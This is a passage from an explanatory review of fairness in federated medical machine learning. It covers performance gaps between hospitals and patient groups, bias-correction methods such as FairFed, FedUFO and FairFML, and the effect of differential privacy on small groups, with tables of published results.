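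The same distinction matters for the two Florida hospitals in the surgical study by Ren and colleagues. In Jacksonville, the model trained only in Gainesville predicted long intensive-care stays less accurately than the federated model, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.87. The federated model corrected 267 of the Gainesville model's false alarms and 191 of its missed cases. Patients without a recorded procedure code were overrepresented in both groups of corrected errors.

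But Jacksonville's own model did better still, so the federated model was an improvement only for a hospital that couldn't train its own and would otherwise use Gainesville's. Using information from before surgery, the federated model significantly outperformed Jacksonville's own model on only one of the nine outcomes, wound complications, where the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.71.

Ren and colleagues suggest that Jacksonville's 18,502 training operations were enough to learn from alone. That would explain why the smaller hospital did not gain more, contrary to what studies of small centers would lead one to expect. If so, the number of records at a hospital may matter more than whether it is the smallest in the federation.

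The AUC may understate how much averaging worsened predictions for Jacksonville. Ren and colleagues also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the share of flagged patients who actually have a complication as the model flags more patients. This measure is often more informative than the AUC for rare outcomes. The table compares centralized training with FedAvg for models that use information from before surgery.

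| Outcome | Gainesville, centralized | Gainesville, FedAvg | Jacksonville, centralized | Jacksonville, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long intensive-care stay | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Sepsis | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Heart or circulation problems | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Long period on a ventilator | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Kidney injury | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Death | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

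FedAvg scored below centralized training for eight of the nine outcomes in Jacksonville but for only one in Gainesville. Most of the differences are within their margins of error, and the outcomes are not independent because they come from the same patients. For long intensive-care stays, however, the two methods' confidence intervals in Jacksonville do not overlap. FedAvg widened the gap between the hospitals from 0.05 with centralized training to 0.12.

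This is some of the better evidence from real patient records that averaging can widen a gap between hospitals. One cause may be that each hospital in the federation prepared its own data, including filling in missing values, whereas the centralized model used combined data. The hospitals could have avoided some of that difference by sharing summary statistics.

### A higher average with a wider spread

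Hospitals may not benefit equally from federated learning, even when it raises average performance. Zhou reports in a conference abstract that, of the methods compared on eICU data, FedProx had the highest overall AUC (about 0.933) but also the largest differences between hospitals.

CHiP-FL, a method proposed in the abstract, groups similar hospitals by size, outcome frequency, missing data and variable distributions. It then trains a model for each hospital while keeping it close to a model for its group and one for the whole federation. This lets a small hospital learn mainly from similar hospitals.

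CHiP-FL had a lower overall AUC, about 0.903, but it reduced a measure of bias related to hospital size from 0.032 to 0.002. Its AUC was about 0.84 at the worst-performing tenth of hospitals. Without the equivalent figure for FedProx, we cannot tell whether CHiP-FL helped those hospitals or only narrowed the differences between hospitals by making the model worse at the others.

The abstract also reports a "variance" of 0.062 in AUC between hospitals for FedProx, but this is probably a standard deviation. AUCs between 0.5 and 1 can have a variance of at most 0.0625, which would require half the hospitals to have a useless model and half a perfect one.

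Tertulino and colleagues also found differences between eICU hospitals, but adapting the shared model to each hospital with one more pass through that hospital's data raised the overall AUC by at most 0.002. Personalization may therefore do little for some federations, even though FedMAP worked well for iron deficiency.

### One safety threshold for 20 hospitals

Hospitals can also share a threshold after training, which can itself create a gap between hospitals. *When Average Calibration Fails* (Shahid, 2026) studied a model that outlines brain tumors, using 1,251 scans from a public collection. The study kept the 20 institutions with at least six patients each, and used half of each institution's scans to set thresholds and the other half to test them. The model came from ordinary training, so the results concern only the choice of threshold.

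The model gives each point in a scan a probability of being tumor. It marks every point with a probability of at least 1 − λ, where λ is an adjustable setting. Raising λ makes the model mark a larger area and miss less of the tumor.

Shahid wanted the model to miss no more than 10% of the tumor on average. The procedure chooses the smallest λ for which

average share missed in n scans + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.10

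The second term is a safety margin for small samples. With 191 scans it is 0.005, but with five it is 0.167, so no setting can meet the condition and the hospital has to use the most cautious one. A hospital needs at least nine scans to meet the condition, and with exactly nine the model must not miss any tumor in them.

Shahid compared a threshold calculated from all the scans together, a separate threshold for each hospital, and two averages of the separate thresholds. The last column of the table is the volume the model marked divided by the true tumor volume.

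| Threshold | Hospitals above 10% missed | Share missed at worst hospital | Relative volume marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans together | 8.0 | 0.178 | 1.5 |
| Separate for each hospital | 1.3 | 0.111 | 83.2 |
| Average weighted by size | 8.3 | 0.186 | 1.4 |
| Simple average | 1.7 | 0.113 | 2.3 |

These are averages over three random divisions of the scans. With one threshold for all scans, the model exceeded the limit at 40% of the hospitals. Separate thresholds solved this, but the marked volume averaged 83 times the tumor's, which would make the outlines useless. Giving every hospital's threshold equal weight kept most of the protection while marking 2.3 times the tumor's volume.

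The 40% figure may overstate how unequal the shared threshold is. The threshold is set to keep the average rate just below the 10% limit, so even if every hospital had the same true rate, chance would put many of them, perhaps nearly half, above it. Small test sets make this worse, and some hospitals had only three scans.

The results at a large institution with 382 patients are stronger evidence of a real gap. The model missed 15% of the tumor there on average. Even if the share missed had a standard deviation of 0.2 across patients, the standard error for the institution's roughly 191 test scans would be only 0.014. The institution supplied 30% of all the scans, so contributing a large share of the data did not prevent the gap.

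Equal weighting worked largely because it made the shared threshold more cautious. For example, if five small hospitals that together hold 2% of the scans need the maximum λ of 1, and the other 15 use 0.95, weighting by size gives an average of 0.951, while a simple average gives 0.963. The small hospitals raise the simple average, which gives every hospital larger outlines. A stricter target for the combined scans might have protected as many hospitals, and the comparison would be fairer if both thresholds marked the same volume.

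Shahid also tested a compromise in which each hospital combines its own results with everyone's. A hospital with n scans gives its own results a weight of n/(n + n₀), where n₀ = 19, so a hospital with 19 scans weights both equally. This reduced the number of hospitals above the limit to 2.7, and the marked volume was 2.0 times the tumor's. Shahid chose 19 by analyzing the same test data, so the method might do less well on new patients.

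The worst results came from choosing hospital thresholds to minimize the total marked volume while limiting the average share missed. The model then missed more than 10% of the tumor at 12.3 hospitals and 35% at the worst one. The average stayed within the limit because the procedure allowed many missed areas at small hospitals with difficult scans. A federation that sets only an average safety target can have the same problem.

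Risk models can have a similar problem if hospitals jointly adjust their predictions to match the average death rate. Tertulino and colleagues compared nine earlier federated studies of patient records, and none of them reported whether predicted risks matched actual ones.

### Results by race, sex and age

Besides the few differences by race described earlier, Ren and colleagues found that their federated models performed differently for men and women in predicting sepsis, blood clots, and heart or circulation problems at both hospitals. In Jacksonville, performance also differed by sex for kidney injury and death. Age affected performance more in Gainesville.

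The centralized model had similar patterns, so federated training probably did not cause most of these gaps. Performance also varied by type of surgery at both hospitals, and all the models did worse for heart, chest and brain surgery. Differences in the operations men and women had could therefore explain some of the gap by sex.

Worse performance in Jacksonville could widen the overall gap by income as well as by race. Jacksonville treated 48% of the patients in the training data who had Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, but only 26% of those with private insurance. Ren and colleagues would not have detected this effect because they compared groups separately at each hospital.

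In the iron-deficiency federation, age also differs by site. The median age was 63 for men and 58 for women in Amsterdam, compared with 46 and 41 at the blood service. A comparison of age groups across both sites would therefore partly measure the difference between a hospital and a donation service. The main results of the live study are for the two sites, and the study of 25 donation centers compared centers and regions, not racial, sex or age groups.

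The EXAM study (Dayan and colleagues, 2021) used vital signs, laboratory results and chest X-rays from 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 would need. Ren and colleagues cite its finding that federated training increased generalizability by 38% compared with local training. They also cite Vaid and colleagues' study of COVID-19 deaths, in which federated models outperformed local ones at most hospitals.

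Neither finding shows whether gaps between patient groups changed, or whether older patients and those from minority groups benefited as much as others. The 38% increase in generalizability mainly reflects the advantage over using one institution's model at another, which is useful for hospitals without enough data to train their own.

### How little evidence comes from real federations

Most research on fairness in federated learning does not use data from the settings it is meant to help. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi) reviewed 121 papers from all fields, published up to December 2024. Fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from a specific field of application, such as medicine.

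Healthcare was the most common motivation for papers that tried to equalize performance between clients. Most of those papers split standard datasets of handwritten digits or everyday photographs among simulated clients, then made the clients differ by rotating images or changing how often each category appeared. Only five used data from a real application, mostly healthcare. Among the papers on gaps between groups, only one both described a real federated use and tested its method on data from such a setting.

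Reviews limited to healthcare find more relevant data but few working systems. Only a few of the 38 studies that Mir and colleagues reviewed reported use in real clinical settings. Thirty-two of the 38 addressed fairness, but the review included only studies that discussed ethics, so this does not show that most federated research addresses fairness. The review also counted a study as addressing fairness if it discussed the subject substantively, even if it did not measure a gap.

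A broader review by Teo and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, found that about 5% of federated healthcare studies involved real deployments. Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues give the figure as 5.2%. Even a real deployment may mean only that a model was trained across real institutions, as in the iron-deficiency study, not that doctors use it to treat patients.

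## Tests of training methods designed to reduce bias

Several research teams have tried to reduce bias in federated models by changing how much weight the server gives each hospital, the loss that training minimizes, how hospitals use the finished model to make decisions, or the version of the model that each hospital keeps. Most clinical tests report smaller gaps between patient groups and a small loss of accuracy. It is harder to tell whether the worse-served patients benefited, because many studies publish the gap but not each group's rates.

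### Changing the hospitals' weights

Under FedAvg, a large hospital with a biased model can pass on much of its bias. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, adjust the hospitals' weights after every round. Each hospital measures the shared model's group gap on its own records, Fₖ, and the server calculates the gap across the whole federation, F. The update is then

Δₖ = |F − Fₖ|

new weight = old weight − β × (Δₖ − average Δ)

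The table shows one update with β = 1, the usual setting in *FairFed*, and an overall gap of 0.12. The last row applies the rule of Poulain and colleagues, which favors hospitals with small gaps.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gap in detection rates | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Distance from overall gap | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| New weight, FairFed | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
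| New weight, Poulain and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

FairFed gives more weight to hospitals whose gap between the two groups is closer than average to the overall gap, even if their own gap is not small. Hospital 2 has the smallest gap but gains no weight, because its distance from the overall gap is exactly average.

FairFed's weights are meant to work alongside local debiasing, in which each hospital corrects its own training data or loss. Local debiasing alone can fail when hospitals have different mixes of patients. In census data from 51 clients, it slightly widened the racial gap in true positive rates, from 0.062 to 0.066. Adding FairFed's weights reduced the gap to 0.050.

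Zhou and Goel (2025), in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, tested FairFed on medical data divided among four simulated hospitals. On chest X-rays, it reduced the average equalized odds difference between men and women from 0.061 to 0.031 and narrowed the gap at all four hospitals. Balanced accuracy fell only from 0.846 to 0.840. But when the hospitals' data were more alike, the gap at one hospital grew from 0.035 to 0.061. On heart recordings (ECGs), FairFed reduced the gap between age groups from 0.342 to 0.308 in the most uneven split but widened it slightly in a less uneven one.

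### Optimizing for the worst-off

Minimax training minimizes the highest loss in any group or at any hospital instead of the average loss:

minimize over w: max over g of F_g(w)

In the earlier example of client drift, the best shared model had w = 0.91, with losses of 0.41 at hospital 1 and 0.04 at hospital 2. The minimax solution has w = 0.76 and a loss of 0.29 at both hospitals. This lowers hospital 1's loss, but it raises hospital 2's loss sevenfold and the average from 0.23 to 0.29.

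Zhang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare*, developed a softer version called FedUFO, which can protect hospitals, patient groups or both. When it protects patient groups, each round has four steps:

1. The server sends out the shared model and a weight for each group.
2. Each hospital trains its copy, multiplying each patient's influence by the weight of the patient's group.
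3. Each hospital returns its copy and the shared model's loss for each group.
4. The server averages the copies and raises the weights of groups with high losses.

In the last step, the server multiplies each weight by an exponential function of the group's loss and rescales the results. For example, if two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.6 and 0.3, one update could change the weights to 0.57 and 0.43. A limit, ρ, controls how unequal the weights can become. With ρ = 0, the method minimizes the average loss, and with no limit, it minimizes only the highest group loss.

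Zhang, Shuai and colleagues tested FedUFO on four medical datasets with simulated hospitals. Compared with FedAvg, it raised accuracy at the worst-performing hospital in all four, by about one percentage point in three and by 10.5 points in the fourth, which had 1,000 seriously ill adults divided between two hospitals. The table shows accuracy on that dataset, with some figures calculated from the published averages and gaps.

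| Training | Smaller hospital | Larger hospital | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 57.1% | 62.8% | 61.6% |
| FedAvg | 54.3% | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| FedUFO | 65.7% | 64.8% | 65.0% |
| Centralized | 65.7% | 69.6% | 68.8% |

FedUFO nearly closed the gap between the hospitals by improving results at the smaller one and worsening them at the larger one. These changes involved few patients, though. The percentages imply test sets of 35 and 125 patients, so FedUFO classified four more patients correctly at the smaller hospital and five fewer at the larger one. Centralized training did as well as FedUFO at the smaller hospital and better at the larger one.

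The demographic test used records of COVID-19 patients in Brazil to predict treatment outcomes. The paper describes the groups as racial in one place and as men and women in another. The table includes AFL, an older minimax method designed to improve results for the hospital where the model performs worst.

| Training | Gap | True positive rate, worst-served group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
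| Local | 0.300 | 12.2% | 57.5% |
| Centralized | 0.265 | 39.9% | 66.2% |
| FedAvg | 0.318 | 36.1% | 62.3% |
| AFL | 0.267 | 28.5% | 59.2% |
| FairFed | 0.211 | 49.8% | 59.3% |
| Poulain and colleagues | 0.174 | 47.2% | 59.2% |
| FedUFO | 0.160 | 61.6% | 61.5% |

AFL, which is designed to protect the worst-off hospital, narrowed the gap but detected fewer cases in the worst-served group of patients. FedUFO raised that group's detection rate by 25 percentage points.

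If the gap is the difference in true positive rate between two groups, FedUFO also raised the better-served group's rate, from about 68% to 78%. Overall accuracy fell slightly, so the model must have produced more false alarms. Part of FedUFO's success may therefore come from flagging more patients, which a hospital could also do by lowering FedAvg's decision threshold.

Minimax training also cannot correct for outcomes that are hard to predict from the recorded variables. A group with such outcomes will have high loss whatever weight it gets, and the extra weight only makes the model worse for everyone else. *Fair Federated Survival Analysis* applies a related method to models that predict the time until an event. The method penalizes the worst errors only among groups that exceed a chosen size, which should make training less sensitive to a few unusual patients.

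### Correcting decisions after training

A hospital can also accept the shared model and correct its decisions locally. In Zhou and Goel's framework, hospitals first train a model with FedAvg. Each hospital then sets four probabilities of flagging a patient in its final decision, one for each combination of the model's decision (flagged or not) and the patient's group. It chooses the values that cause the fewest errors while giving both groups the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

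Equalizing error rates by randomly changing a model's predictions can mean worse care. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in group A, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 in group B. Random changes cannot raise group B's true positive rate without also raising its false positive rate, so the hospital has to worsen the results for group A. It can match group B's rates by keeping a random 85% of the flags in group A and flagging a random 18% of that group's other patients. If fewer than a quarter of all patients were ill, flagging nobody would produce the fewest errors while keeping the two groups' rates equal.

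Zhou and Goel also tested a gentler correction, in which each hospital retrains only the last layer of the neural network with a penalty for unequal error rates. The table shows the results of both methods on 15,766 ECGs, which the model classified as normal or abnormal. The gap is the difference between patients over 60 and younger patients in the most uneven split.

| Method | Average gap | Average balanced accuracy | Lowest balanced accuracy at any hospital |
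|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.342 | 0.790 | 0.734 |
| Random changes | 0.044 | 0.684 | 0.581 |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.299 | 0.803 | 0.771 |

Random changes nearly eliminated the gap but lowered balanced accuracy at every hospital, in one case to 0.581, where guessing would score 0.5. Zhou and Goel do not report error rates for each age group, but a loss this large suggests that the method mainly harmed the better-served patients. Retraining the last layer improved average accuracy and slightly narrowed the average gap, although the gap grew at two of the four hospitals.

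On chest X-rays, random changes reduced the gap from an original value of only 0.061 to 0.039, with almost no loss of performance. The gap was harder to close on the ECG task, perhaps because 56% of the younger patients had a normal ECG, compared with 23% of those over 60.

Local correction lets hospitals choose their own definition of fairness, and they do not need to share anything about patients' race or sex during training. But each hospital can calculate the correction only from its own patients' data.

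### Fairness penalties in cardiac arrest

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FairFML*, add a penalty during training instead. Each hospital minimizes

loss + λ × (average difference in score between men and women with the same outcome) + γ × ‖w‖²

One study used records of 7,425 people who had a cardiac arrest outside a hospital and whose hearts started beating again before they reached one. A logistic regression predicted whether each patient would leave the hospital with good brain function, as 10.7% did. The researchers divided the patients among four or six simulated hospitals whose patients differed in race or age.

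They added the penalty to both FedAvg and Per-FedAvg, a personalized method in which each hospital trains the shared model further on its own data. The table gives the equalized odds difference between men and women, averaged over hospitals.

| Simulated hospitals | Local | Centralized | FedAvg | FairFML | FairFML, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, differing in race | 0.135 | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
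| Four, differing in age | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| Six, differing in race | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.116 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Six, differing in age | 0.142 | 0.155 | 0.146 | 0.062 | 0.059 |

FairFML roughly halved FedAvg's gap and lowered the average AUC by about 0.01. Across the four tests, the shared FairFML model had a smaller gap than each hospital's own model at all 20 simulated hospitals, but its AUC was lower at 17 of them, by at most 0.026.

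Li, Wu and colleagues do not publish separate error rates for men and women. They report the difference and the ratio between the shares of men and women who the model predicts will recover well, which is enough to calculate each share. The table shows two contrasting hospitals.

| Simulated hospital | Higher and lower share, FedAvg | Higher and lower share, FairFML |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest patients, four-hospital test | 25.7%, 11.6% | 25.5%, 18.5% |
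| Youngest patients, six-hospital test | 42.6%, 29.4% | 22.5%, 15.8% |

At the first hospital, the gap narrowed because the model predicted a good recovery for more patients of the sex with the lower share of such predictions. At the second, the model predicted a good recovery for about half as many men and half as many women, so the gap narrowed while the ratio between the shares hardly changed. If the same sex had the higher share under both methods, the shares fell for both sexes at eight of the 20 hospitals. The smaller gap therefore does not show that the worse-served sex consistently gained.

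FairFML's gaps are also smaller than chance alone would be expected to produce. Hospitals in the four-hospital tests had an average of about 59 test patients who recovered well. If 60% of these patients were men and the model identified 80% of good recoveries in each sex, random variation alone would produce an average measured gap of about 0.08. The paper describes training and test data but no separate data for tuning, so the researchers may have chosen settings that happened to suit these test patients.

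### Personalization aimed at fairness

Hospitals with different mixes of patients may need different corrections. Lei and colleagues therefore train an accurate shared model, w, and let each hospital keep a fairer version of it, θₖ. Their method, pFedFair, minimizes the average over hospitals of

Fₖ(w) + λ × [Fₖ(θₖ) + η × gapₖ(θₖ)] + (λγ/2) × ‖θₖ − w‖²

The first term makes the shared model accurate, the bracketed part makes the hospital's own model accurate and fair, and the last term keeps the two models close. Ditto has a similar last term but no fairness term, which may help explain why Wang and colleagues found that Ditto usually left wider gaps than FedAvg.

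Personalization can narrow gaps between groups without a fairness term, but the effect depends on group size. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Enhancing Group Fairness in Federated Learning through Personalization*, predicted employment from census data. All five personalized methods had smaller local gaps than FedAvg between men and women, who were about equally numerous. For white and non-white people, the methods that trained separate models for clusters of similar clients did slightly worse than FedAvg. Each of those models had fewer non-white people to learn from. A hospital with few minority patients would face the same tradeoff.

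FairLoRA, the method Li, Wen and colleagues developed for eye images and chest X-rays, personalizes by patient group instead of by hospital. Its results on the MIMIC-CXR images are one of the clearest clinical examples of a gap narrowing because performance improved for the worse-served group.

### Small groups and the hospitals that treat them

Changing the weights to reduce bias could reduce the influence of the hospitals that treat the most minority patients. Hospital 3 in the FairFed example could be such a hospital, and both rules lower its weight because its gap is large. If the gaps stayed the same, FairFed would lower its weight from 0.20 to 0.12 in the first update and to 0.04 in the second. The third update would make the weight negative, because the formula has no minimum.

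FairFed cannot measure a gap between patient groups at a hospital that treats only minority patients, so it uses the difference between the hospital's accuracy and the federation's average. If the shared model works badly for those patients, this difference also reduces the hospital's weight in the federation.

These outcomes are possible but not inevitable. A hospital with many patients from both groups may have a small gap and gain influence. Both weighting methods also raised the worst-served group's detection rate in the COVID-19 test. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning (2023)* uses a safer formula, which multiplies each hospital's original weight by exp(−β × distance from the overall gap). With β = 1, hospital 3's weight would fall to 0.18 and stay there unless the gaps changed. Minimax methods avoid the problem by giving more weight to whichever hospital or group has the highest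 loss.

Chance differences are harder to correct. If a model detects 70% of deaths in both groups, a hospital with 100 deaths in each group would measure an average gap of 0.05 by chance alone, while one with 190 in one group and 10 in the other would measure 0.12. FairFed could therefore penalize a hospital for having very few minority patients or very few others. Measuring the gap again in each round does little to reduce this error because the hospital uses the same patients.

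The cardiac arrest data probably contain an example of such noise. Li, Wu and colleagues also measured the gap between men and women within each racial group. It was 0.08 for white patients (about 587 good recoveries in the full dataset), 0.16 for Black patients (about 116), 0.25 for Hispanic patients (about 46) and 0.39 for Asian patients (about 44). The gap grew as the number of good recoveries fell. They interpret the results as differences between racial groups, but chance could explain much of the pattern.

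Tests of correction methods can also leave out the hardest cases. Zhou and Goel considered a more uneven split but dropped it because some clients had at most one person in some combinations of group and outcome.

One proposed way to reduce bias is to add synthetic records for patients who are rare in the data. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance*, combine this approach with FairFML's penalty. Their method, FedIDA, copies the records of real patients from rare combinations of group and outcome, adding random noise to the measurements, until every combination reaches a target number. They report improvements on all their fairness measures, even with eight patient groups, some of which made up less than 1% of the data.

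Synthetic records can keep a small group from being ignored in training, but they cannot show what the hospital's future patients from that group will be like, because one hundred noisy copies of three patients contain information about only those three. Wu, Zhou and colleagues prove that balancing the data makes a smaller gap between groups likely, but their proof covers the gap measured on the synthetic data and assumes that those data resemble the true population. The guarantee gets stronger as synthetic records are added, even if the hospital gains no new real patients.

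Alternatively, the server could give a hospital's own gap less weight when it is based on few patients and rely more on the overall gap, much as Shahid did with safety thresholds. This would reduce noise but could hide a real problem at an unusual hospital.

### Why a successful correction does not identify the cause

Narrowing the gap in a federated model does not show that federation caused it. In all four cardiac arrest tests, FedAvg's average gap was 0.004 to 0.009 smaller than the centralized model's, so averaging had added no bias to remove. FairFML still cut the gap roughly in half.

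In the COVID-19 test, the gap was 0.318 with FedAvg and 0.265 with centralized training, an averaging effect of +0.053. FedUFO reduced FedAvg's gap by 0.158. Undoing the averaging effect could account for at most 0.053 of that reduction, so at least about two-thirds of it must have corrected differences that centralized training would also have left.

Researchers could learn more about the cause of the gap by applying the same correction to a centralized model. If the gap shrank by a similar amount, the data and the type of model would be the most likely causes. If the correction helped only the federated model, averaging would be a more plausible cause.

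The two-hospital test of seriously ill patients comes closest to showing that a correction undid harm from averaging. The accuracy gap between the hospitals was 3.9 percentage points with centralized training and 14.5 with FedAvg, and FedUFO restored the smaller hospital's accuracy to the centralized level. But that recovery amounted to correct predictions for four more patients, and the researchers did not apply FedUFO's correction to the centralized model.

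## Privacy protection and the difficulty of checking for bias

Correcting bias usually requires knowing how well the model works for each group of patients. Federations often add privacy protections that hide this information. One of them, differential privacy, can also widen performance gaps between groups.

Hospitals add privacy protections to federated learning because records can leak even when they stay at the hospital. The parameters a hospital sends to the server depend on its records, and *Private, fair and accurate* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2023) notes that attackers can reconstruct training data piece by piece from a federated system. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three protections. Encryption stops outsiders from reading updates on their way to the server. Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the hospitals'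 updates. Of the three, only differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal about any one record.

### How differential privacy can cost small groups more

Suppose that M is a training procedure with some randomness in it, and that D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

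A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, including a patient's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ, while with ε = 8 the limit is nearly 3,000 times.

Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of records:

1. For each record, they calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that the record calls for.
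2. They shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, which is called clipping.
3. They add up the gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. They divide by the batch size and update the model.

Clipping caps the influence of any one record, and the noise masks the remaining influence. Suppose a batch has 95 patients from group A and 5 from group B, and each group's predictions depend on a separate parameter. The model already fits group A fairly well, so each of its patients contributes a gradient of 1. It fits group B poorly, so each of those patients contributes a gradient of 4. The clipping limit is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5.

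| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradients before clipping | 95 | 20 |
| Sum of gradients after clipping | 95 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that the step goes the wrong way | Almost zero | 16% |

Clipping removes three-quarters of group B's influence and none of group A's. The noise is the same for both parameters, but it is as large as group B's remaining influence. So clipping harms groups that the model fits badly, and noise harms groups with few patients. A small group whose outcomes are easy to predict may lose very little.

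Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first demonstrated this effect in neural networks. In a test on handwritten digits, they cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Accuracy on that digit was 97% with ordinary training, 93% with either clipping or noise alone, and 77% with both, at ε = 6.23. Accuracy on the digit 2, which had its full set of images, fell only from 99% to 98%.

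Some common remedies for bias don't combine easily with differential privacy. If developers copy a record five times or give it five times the weight, it can have five times the influence, and the privacy calculation no longer holds. Several of the corrections for small groups described earlier have this problem and would need more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee.

One federated test of privacy protection used Reddit posts from 80,000 people to predict the next word in a sentence. The server clipped each participant's whole update to a maximum size, instead of clipping individual gradients. Compared with ordinary federated training, accuracy fell for people with moderately large vocabularies and rose for those with very small ones. In a hospital federation, the same method would probably restrict hospitals with unusual patients most, because their updates would tend to be the largest.

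### Clinical tests on pooled records

*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) tested differential privacy on 21,877 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and 112,120 chest X-rays, using only centralized training. The table shows the AUC for logistic regression on the intensive-care stays and for a neural network on the X-rays.

| Task | No privacy | Weak privacy | Strong privacy |
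|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Stay longer than three days | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-ray diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

With strong privacy, the gaps between Black and white patients in the records (ε = 3.54) and between men and women in the X-rays (ε = 0.84) barely changed. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the loss of accuracy, since a model no better than chance performs equally badly for every group.

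They also estimated how much each group's training records helped the logistic regression predict deaths. Without privacy protection, other Black patients' records helped most in predicting Black patients' outcomes, but with strong protection, white patients' records helped most. The average influence of Black patients' records on these predictions fell from 0.44 to 0.12, but the standard deviations across test patients were 2.19 and 1.45, so the averages are a poor guide to any one patient.

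Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found much smaller losses. They also used centralized training, with 153,502 chest X-rays to train the network and 39,809 more to test it. The table gives the average AUC over eight findings, from the version published in 2024 as *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*.

| Patients | Training images | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 |
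|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 153,502 | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.831 |
| Men | 100,659 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
| Women | 52,843 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 80 or older | 21,137 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

The researchers conclude that privacy protection largely did not amplify discrimination. The table supports this for sex, but the gap between the youngest and oldest patients was larger at all six privacy levels they tested than without privacy protection, and about 50% larger at the strictest level.

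The model performed best on young patients, who were also the smallest group. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients cooperate better during imaging. Privacy protection reduced accuracy most for findings that were already hard to detect, and the loss had almost no correlation (0.06) with the number of images showing the finding.

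Pretraining probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' X-ray results. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues started with a small network already trained on 210,652 public chest X-rays, so it needed less information from the protected images. They report that pretraining seemed to help underrepresented groups most. Pretraining may not be available for every disease, and the privacy guarantee does not cover the patients in the public data.

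They had no pretrained network for their second task, detecting pancreatic cancer in CT scans, and only 975 scans for training. At ε = 1.06, the AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.967 for men and from 0.990 to 0.935 for women, so the gap between them roughly tripled. These are averages of only three training runs, and the researchers found no consistent trend by sex in their main fairness measure, the difference in accuracy. They found that strict privacy disadvantaged some age groups, but they didn't compare patients by race in either task.

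### Tests in federations

There is much less evidence from federations. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies published up to March 2025 and lists only five that examined how privacy affected fairness between patient groups. All five used centralized training, and three came from Tayebi Arasteh's team. The list omits the study by Suriyakumar and colleagues, which also used centralized training.

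In a newer federated learning simulation on hip and knee X-rays, Alam and colleagues compared patient groups with and without privacy noise. The noise narrowed the gaps between groups under one training method and widened them under another.

Rahman and colleagues tested differential privacy in a federation of 13 European cities, using survey and laboratory data from 4,716 men who have sex with men, of whom 10.5% had HIV. Without differential privacy, the AUC was 0.607 for federated training and 0.565 for local training. Their private method reached 0.629 to 0.650, but only with ε between 22 and 224 in the least protected city. Even ε = 22 allows one record to make a result billions of times more likely, so they consider the privacy guarantee meaningless. With stronger privacy, the AUC was 0.553 at ε = 8 and 0.524 at ε = 4, which is close to chance.

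Researchers found that the smallest city determined the privacy of the whole federation. If every hospital trains on batches of 32, a hospital with 320 records uses each record in 10% of its batches, while a hospital with 3,200 uses each in 1%. With the same amount of noise, patients at the small hospital get weaker protection. Giving them equal protection takes more noise, which makes it harder for the model to learn from their records. This could widen the gap between hospitals in a way that centralized training would not.

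The study measured differences between cities, with very uncertain results, and did not compare patient groups. It therefore cannot settle whether differential privacy widens gaps between those groups in a federation.

### Measuring a gap without seeing the records

Someone has to check the shared model for bias, whether or not the federation uses differential privacy. In *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, the federated and centralized models had almost the same overall detection rate but very different gaps between groups. The table gives these gaps as percentage-point differences in the share of cases missed.

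| Comparison | Centralized | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Low and middle socioeconomic status | 13.3 | −0.9 |
| Arab patients and the general population | 11.2 | 2.0 |

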